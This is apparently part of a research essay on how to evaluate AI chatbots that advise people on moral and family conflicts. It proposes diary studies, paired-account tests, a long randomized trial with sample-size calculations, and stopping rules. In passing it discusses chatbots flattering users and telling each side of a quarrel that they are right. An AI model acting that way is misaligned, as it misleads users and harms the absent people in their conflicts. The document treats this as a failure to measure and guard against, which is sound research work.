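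The values could instead come from a public process. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about model behavior and compared their views with its Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. The survey gave outsiders a voice, but OpenAI ran it and chose which changes to adopt, so it was closer to a consultation than a vote. A binding vote would raise a deeper objection, because most people may think that a promise to a brother should yield to a mother's questions, but a majority has no clear right to settle how Dana's family handles its secrets. Small groups could also easily lose out, since a community that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members in a random sample of 1,000 people.

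Finally, religious and cultural communities could run their own systems, like the Catholic adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu imagined. Some believers already take religious questions to general chatbots, and they might prefer one that their own teachers had helped to design. Separate systems would also reduce the risk of one model's leaning spreading everywhere, unless the communities all built on the same few models. But communities disagree internally, and those who already have authority will usually control the system. If a daughter doubts her family's rules about marriage, the chatbot might just repeat them to her. She needs to be able to ask someone else, which she can't do if her community allows her to use only its own adviser.

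A mixture seems better than any of these alone. OpenAI's system is already partly a mixture, since the company fixes some rules, users can change many others, and a survey has influenced both. The company still decides which rules users can't change. This matters little for most of Dana's question, because she can ask the chatbot to start from loyalty, from honesty or from her aunt's beliefs about eldest sons. It matters more if she asks for help deceiving her mother about the loans. A developer is entitled to set a limit there that Dana can't remove, because her mother would bear the loss and can't object. The same reason doesn't entitle the developer to fix how much weight Dana should give to loyalty, and a short public list of fixed rules would help outsiders notice if it tried.

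## What evidence would responsible design need?

Before a developer can find out whether its chatbot helps people like Dana, it has to decide what would count as helping. Hospitals have faced this problem for decades. When doctors, nurses and families disagree about whether to keep treating a dying patient, many hospitals can call in an ethicist. These ethicists are trained and can talk to everyone involved, but researchers still can't say with confidence how much good they do.

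### How hospitals have tried to measure moral help

Hospitals mostly offer two kinds of help. In clinical ethics consultation, an ethicist or a committee looks into a case and usually recommends something. In moral case deliberation, a facilitator leads the staff through a discussion of a case but doesn't advise them.

*Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered controlled studies up to September 2018 and found only four randomised trials, with 1,165 intensive-care patients. None of the trials measured moral distress, quality of life or how far patients took part in decisions, although the reviewers considered all three to be main outcomes. One trial measured satisfaction with care. Among doctors and nurses, 86.1% gave a high rating when an ethicist was involved and 81.4% when none was. Among patients and relatives, 74.8%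 gave a high rating with an ethicist and 83.6% without. Both differences could be due to chance, but a survey of staff alone would have missed the lower satisfaction among patients and relatives when an ethicist was involved.

The most impressive result came from Taiwan, where Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, randomly assigned 62 patients to a consultation or to usual care. They recorded a consensus about treatment in 85% of the consultation cases and 24% of the others. But they defined consensus differently in the two groups. A consultation case counted if the hospital followed any option the consultant had suggested, while a usual-care case counted only if the family and the medical team agreed. The researchers also asked only the medical team, so a case could have counted as a consensus even if a doctor followed the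 consultant's suggestion over a daughter's objections.

Satisfaction isn't a safer measure. Chen and colleagues point out that a doctor may be satisfied because the consultant took his side, while a family may dislike excellent help because it led to a decision they didn't want. Chatbot user ratings have the same problem.

Even a fair comparison can give mixed results, and whether an intervention worked may then depend on what one thinks it was for. In *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025) randomly chose five of nine hospital wards in Sweden to hold an hour-long ethics discussion every month for six months. Staff on those wards rated their ethical climate higher, which roughly means that people could talk openly about ethical problems. Their moral distress, the frustration and guilt of being unable to give the care they believe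 in, was no lower overall.

*Do we understand the intervention?* (Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues, 2019) explains why a single measure doesn't suit every kind of help. Moral case deliberation assumes that the staff have the moral expertise, so it makes sense to measure how well they reflect afterwards. An ethicist who steps in to prevent a conflict claims some expertise of her own, so measuring what happens to patients makes more sense. Chatbots differ in the same way. A Socratic assistant should make Dana better at judging the next case, while a chatbot that tells her to give her brother until Sunday needs to give her the right advice.

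Asking participants what they value didn't settle the matter either. A questionnaire for moral case deliberation, the Euro-MCD, began in 2014 with 26 possible outcomes. *Field-Testing the Euro-MCD Instrument* reports that over 69% of participants rated every one of them quite or very important, so the ratings gave little basis for shortening the list. De Snoo-Trimp, de Vet and colleagues (2020), in *Moral competence, moral teamwork and moral action*, cut it to 15. They relied partly on ethical theory, because the outcomes people value aren't necessarily the ones the discussions should aim at. They also changed the wording. The old questionnaire asked whether people listened "more seriously" to others, which assumes an improvement, while the new one asks how they listen now. A chatbot trial should make the same change, because people may answer yes to "Did it help you think more clearly?"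 out of politeness.

Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, reviewed 48 studies and found that few used validated measures. They want researchers to agree on a core outcome set, a group of outcomes that every trial reports. Agreement may be hard to reach, since *How to reach agreement* warns that different consensus methods can produce contrasting results. Bell and colleagues still think it is possible. An outcome is easier to defend if it fits the patient's lasting values or avoids a harm that patients and clinicians both want to avoid. For example, Dana, her brother and their mother disagree about the secret, but none of them wants the mother to lose her home.

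### A record of conflicts as they happen

The first study would identify what a chatbot needs to be good at. Earlier researchers counted moral acts, conversations and remembered quarrels, and the John Templeton Foundation has funded a study of Americans' beliefs about civic obligations. Researchers still lack records that people in more than one country make while they are undecided.

Researchers could recruit 600 people in each of six countries with different languages and different ideas about what families owe each other. Every evening for three weeks, they would ask participants by phone message, "Since yesterday, have you been unsure what was right, or known what was right and found it hard to do?" Someone with an ongoing problem could say yes every night, so researchers would also ask whether the problem was new. If 40% of participants in a country reported at least one problem, the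 margin of error would be about four percentage points, provided the sample was representative.

One prompt a day is probably enough. Pavarini and Singh chose a single daily prompt for their teenage participants because it asks less of people and lets them describe a whole experience. People can tolerate more for a few weeks. In *Social Support Predicts Differential Use, but not Differential Effectiveness, of Expressive Suppression*, 179 adults in Melbourne answered 84% of about nine prompts a day for 21 days, though their pay depended on answering. Longer studies seem to be harder on people. In *Distress Tolerance as a Moderator of Affective Forecasting Effects*, students received up to six prompts a day for eight weeks and answered at least one on about 32 of the 56 days. Two three-week periods, six months apart, would probably work better than one long period and would show which conflicts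 had continued.

Asking people about right and wrong every evening may make them notice more instances of each. To measure this effect, the researchers could message a random fifth of the participants only at the end of each week and compare their weekly totals with those of the participants asked every evening.

They would then interview about 50 people in each country, in their own language, within days of a conflict. The interviewer would find out whether the person lacked facts, faced competing obligations, was tempted, or disagreed with someone about what is right, and whom the person had consulted. The answers would determine how a chatbot should begin. If most people who ask "What should I do?" already know the answer and are frightened, it should start by asking whether they have decided. If the pattern differs a lot between Japan and Brazil, it should begin differently in each country.

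### Both sides of the same quarrel

Dana could retell her story to a chatbot from her brother's point of view, but she would be guessing at his version. A second study would use his actual account.

The researchers would enrol 400 pairs of siblings, partners, friends and colleagues before there was a particular quarrel to study. Inviting Dana's brother after hearing her story would reveal that she had talked. Every month, each person would privately describe the hardest thing between the two of them, and the researchers would use only the months in which both described the same conflict. This design protects secrets, but it misses grievances that only one person knows about, and people who have stopped speaking wouldn't enrol.

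A chatbot would then advise on each conflict three times, hearing one person, then the other, then both. Researchers can count some errors without deciding who was right. Suppose in 120 of 400 conflicts it tells each person separately, "You're in the right and the other one is in the wrong." Both verdicts can't be true, so at least 120 of the 800 replies it gave after hearing only one person are false, or 15%. The real figure could be much higher, because this check misses the error when the chatbot wrongly blames the same person both times. Whenever it blames the same person both times, a panel would read both accounts and judge the advice, and the researchers would report how often the panel disagreed with the chatbot.

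Researchers could use the same accounts to test possible remedies. One version of the chatbot would first ask what the other person would say. Another would give its usual advice and add that the advice was based on only one side. Human readers would also give advice from one account, to show how much of the error comes from missing the other side and how much comes from the chatbot. If asking for the other side removes most of the error, developers should make the chatbot ask for it. If nothing removes the error, the chatbot can still help Dana plan a conversation with her brother, but it shouldn't tell her what kind of person he is.

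### A trial that lasts for months

The third study would test whether AI help is better than what people would otherwise do. Existing trials mostly compared one chatbot with another, or followed people for only a few weeks. This study would randomly assign adults with a current moral conflict to talk to a chatbot, talk to a friend of their choice, see a counsellor, write about the problem alone for 20 minutes, or get no help from the researchers. The researchers would contact them again after one month and after six.

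The main outcomes would be these:

- **Later endorsement.** Would the person make the same choice again, knowing what she knows now? People tend to defend what they have done, so Dana would also write down at the start what she would most regret. Six months later, the researchers could check whether it had happened.
- **Repair.** The relationship counts as repaired only if both people, asked separately, say that they can deal with each other normally and that the matter no longer stands between them.
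- **The other person's view.** Her brother may hate a decision that was fair to him. It is therefore better to ask whether she gave him a chance to explain than whether he liked the result.
- **Unaided judgment.** Everyone would judge new cases without help, before the trial and at the end.

Singer and colleagues have already divided their 40 stories into two matched sets of 20, so that people can respond to one set before an experiment and the other after it. But the altruistic choice isn't always the better one, so the trial would also need pairs of stories that differ in one important detail, such as whether the mother is lending savings or rent money. People with good judgment should notice that the detail matters and be able to explain why.

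Developers may least welcome the comparison with private writing, because if 20 minutes with a notebook works as well as the chatbot, they have no good reason to advertise moral guidance. The comparison with a friend would show whether the chatbot should encourage people to ask someone they know before it offers an opinion. Researchers should report all four outcomes whatever they find, since a chatbot could easily improve the first and worsen the third.

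### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that 30% of relationships are repaired without help, and that a developer would think the chatbot worthwhile if it raised this to 36%. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.30 and *p*₂ is 0.36. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.842 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the six-point rise if it is real. The first bracket squared is about 7.85, the second is 0.21 + 0.2304 = 0.4404, and the last squared is 0.0036. So *n* is 7.85 × 0.4404 ÷ 0.0036, or about 960 people in each group.

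The size of the difference affects the required sample size most because the formula squares it. Detecting a rise of 20 points, from 30% to 50%, would take only about 90 people per group, while detecting a rise of three points would take about 3,760. A trial with 100 people in each group would probably miss a six-point effect, so finding no difference would not rule one out.

Some participants will drop out. If a fifth do, the researchers must recruit 960 ÷ 0.8 = 1,200 per group to finish with 960, or 6,000 for all five groups. Adding a fifth to 960 gives only 1,152, which would leave about 922. The Swedish researchers seem to have made this small mistake when they raised their target from 35 people per group to 42. They also lost more people than they had allowed for, since only 58 of the 80 who completed the first questionnaires finished all three rounds.

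Recruiting more people doesn't correct the bias that arises when those with worse outcomes are more likely to drop out. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, and 360 of the 1,200 relationships in each group are repaired, or 30%. If 240 people who are still estranged leave the chatbot group, researchers will find 360 repairs among the remaining 960, or 37.5%, and the chatbot will appear to have beaten the target. Researchers should therefore keep trying to reach people who stop answering, and show how the result would change if those people had done badly.

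Many people assigned to the group without help will consult a chatbot anyway. In the Taiwanese trial, four of the 29 patients assigned to usual care received a consultation. Chen and colleagues rightly kept them in their original group for the main analysis, because moving them would have undone the random assignment. But keeping them there makes a real effect look smaller. If a fifth of the group without help used a chatbot and benefited as much as the people given help, the repair rate in that group would be 31.2%, and the trial would need about 1,520 people per group after dropout.

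A trial that compares the chatbot with four alternatives has four chances of finding a difference that isn't real. Testing each comparison at the 1.25% significance level would keep the overall risk below 5%, but it would raise the required sample size from the original 960 to about 1,360. The trial would be expensive, though not for a company whose product already advises millions of people.

### When ordinary good advice does harm

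An average benefit can hide harm to some users. If advice raises the chance of repairing a relationship by seven percentage points for 96% of users and lowers it by 18 points for the other 4%, the average gain is still six points. A sample of 1,200 users would include only about 48 of those harmed, far too few to study. Researchers need to recruit such people separately and measure outcomes that suit them.

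For someone in a coercive relationship, repair may be the wrong goal. A woman might ask a chatbot whether she owes her boyfriend an apology for seeing her sister without telling him. Advising her to talk to him honestly about how she feels could put her in danger, though it is sensible advice for most couples. Researchers should begin with written cases and ask people who work in domestic-abuse services to check whether the chatbot recognises control and avoids recommending a confrontation. They should complete that check before working with perhaps 200 people whom those services already support. They would measure participants' safety, their access to money and friends, and whether they felt freer to decide. Researchers must never contact a participant's partner, and they should assume that the partner may read the participant's phone. The results would settle when a chatbot should stop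 advising on the relationship and help the user reach a trained person.

Adolescents need their own study because they are still learning to make moral judgments and often can't leave the people they are in conflict with. The study could follow several hundred 13- to 17-year-olds for a year, mainly measuring how well they judge without the chatbot and how much time they spend confiding in friends. This would show whether the chatbot should withhold recommendations from younger users, or always ask first for their own view. Pavarini and Singh cite children's right, under the United Nations convention, to express their views on matters that affect them, which is a good reason to let teenagers help choose what the study measures. Consent is difficult because a parent normally has to agree, and the parent may be the cause of the teenager's problem. Full anonymity would encourage frank answers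 but prevent researchers from helping a 14-year-old who reported abuse.

Scrupulosity is obsessive moral doubt, and clinicians often treat it as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone with it might ask a chatbot whether she lied when she told a colleague she was "fine". If the chatbot says no, she might feel better for ten minutes and then wonder whether she described her tone of voice accurately. If it gives her a careful list of considerations instead, she has more to worry about. Every answer could be kind and correct, and she might rate the conversation highly, even if the conversation as a whole makes her worse.

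To test whether a chatbot should at some point stop answering the same question, clinicians could randomly assign patients either to an ordinary chatbot or to one that notices repeated questions, declines to reassure them again and encourages them to carry on with what they were doing. They would measure symptoms, hours lost to doubt and how many times patients asked for reassurance. The trial can be fairly small because symptom scores carry more information than a yes-or-no outcome. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation needs about 63 people per group (2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.5²), or 79 if a fifth drop out.

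### People who never agreed to take part

Dana can consent to a study, but her story includes her brother's unemployment, his debts and perhaps her mother's bank balance. Removing names doesn't protect them, because an aunt would still recognize "a man who lost his job in March and is borrowing from his mother", even if a stranger wouldn't.

Researchers can avoid collecting much of this. Software on Dana's phone could label a conversation as "promise, sibling, money" and send only the labels. The people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues similarly shared no text. In the trial, researchers don't need Dana's transcripts to learn whether she would make the same choice again. The study of pairs does need full accounts, so both people should agree beforehand that a chatbot will read them, and should know that neither will ever see the other's. If an account exposes someone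 outside the pair, such as the mother, the researchers should change the details or leave the account out.

Nobody should treat Dana's consent to research as consent to other uses of these accounts, such as training a commercial model. The product needs the same care. If she shares a tablet with her mother, a chatbot that remembers conversations could reveal the secret while helping with a shopping list. A developer should test for this by planting invented secrets in conversations and checking whether the chatbot later reveals them.

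Participants also need to know, before they write anything, what researchers will do if they read that someone is in danger. No trial should give people with real family conflicts six months with a chatbot designed to flatter them, because short experiments have already shown enough of the harm to make that indefensible.

### Findings that should stop or narrow deployment

Developers should publish their stopping rules before they see any results, and people outside the company should apply them. Otherwise almost any disappointment can become a reason for further study while the product stays on sale. These would be reasonable rules:

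| Finding | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The other person fares clearly worse than when the user gets no help, even if users are pleased | Stop giving verdicts and recommendations about absent people |
| The chatbot regularly tells both sides of a quarrel that they are right | Withdraw verdicts until a new version passes the test |
| Results are no better than private writing | Stop promoting moral guidance, and keep to facts and help with wording |
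| Unaided judgment declines over six months | Ask for the user's own view first, and stop recommending if the decline continues |
| People with scrupulosity get worse | Limit repeated reassurance for everyone |
| Advice increases danger in coercive relationships | Stop relationship advice wherever the system can't reliably recognise coercion |
| Benefits appear in some countries and harm in others | Offer the service only where it has been shown to help |

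The rule about coercion depends on how well a system can recognise it. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 conversations about relationships involve coercion, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It will correctly flag 1,600 conversations, wrongly flag 9,800, and miss 400. The system's response to a flag therefore has to be harmless to the many people who are wrongly flagged, and its ordinary advice has to be safe enough for people whose coercion goes undetected.

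Even a large trial will miss very rare harms. If none of 1,200 people in the chatbot group comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of people. That would be 2,500 people in every million users. So even if a chatbot passes every test, its developer should still release it gradually, give users and their relatives a way to report harm, and let an independent group suspend the service. The developer should also repeat the two-sided test on every new model, because people may be using a different model by the time a six-month trial ends.
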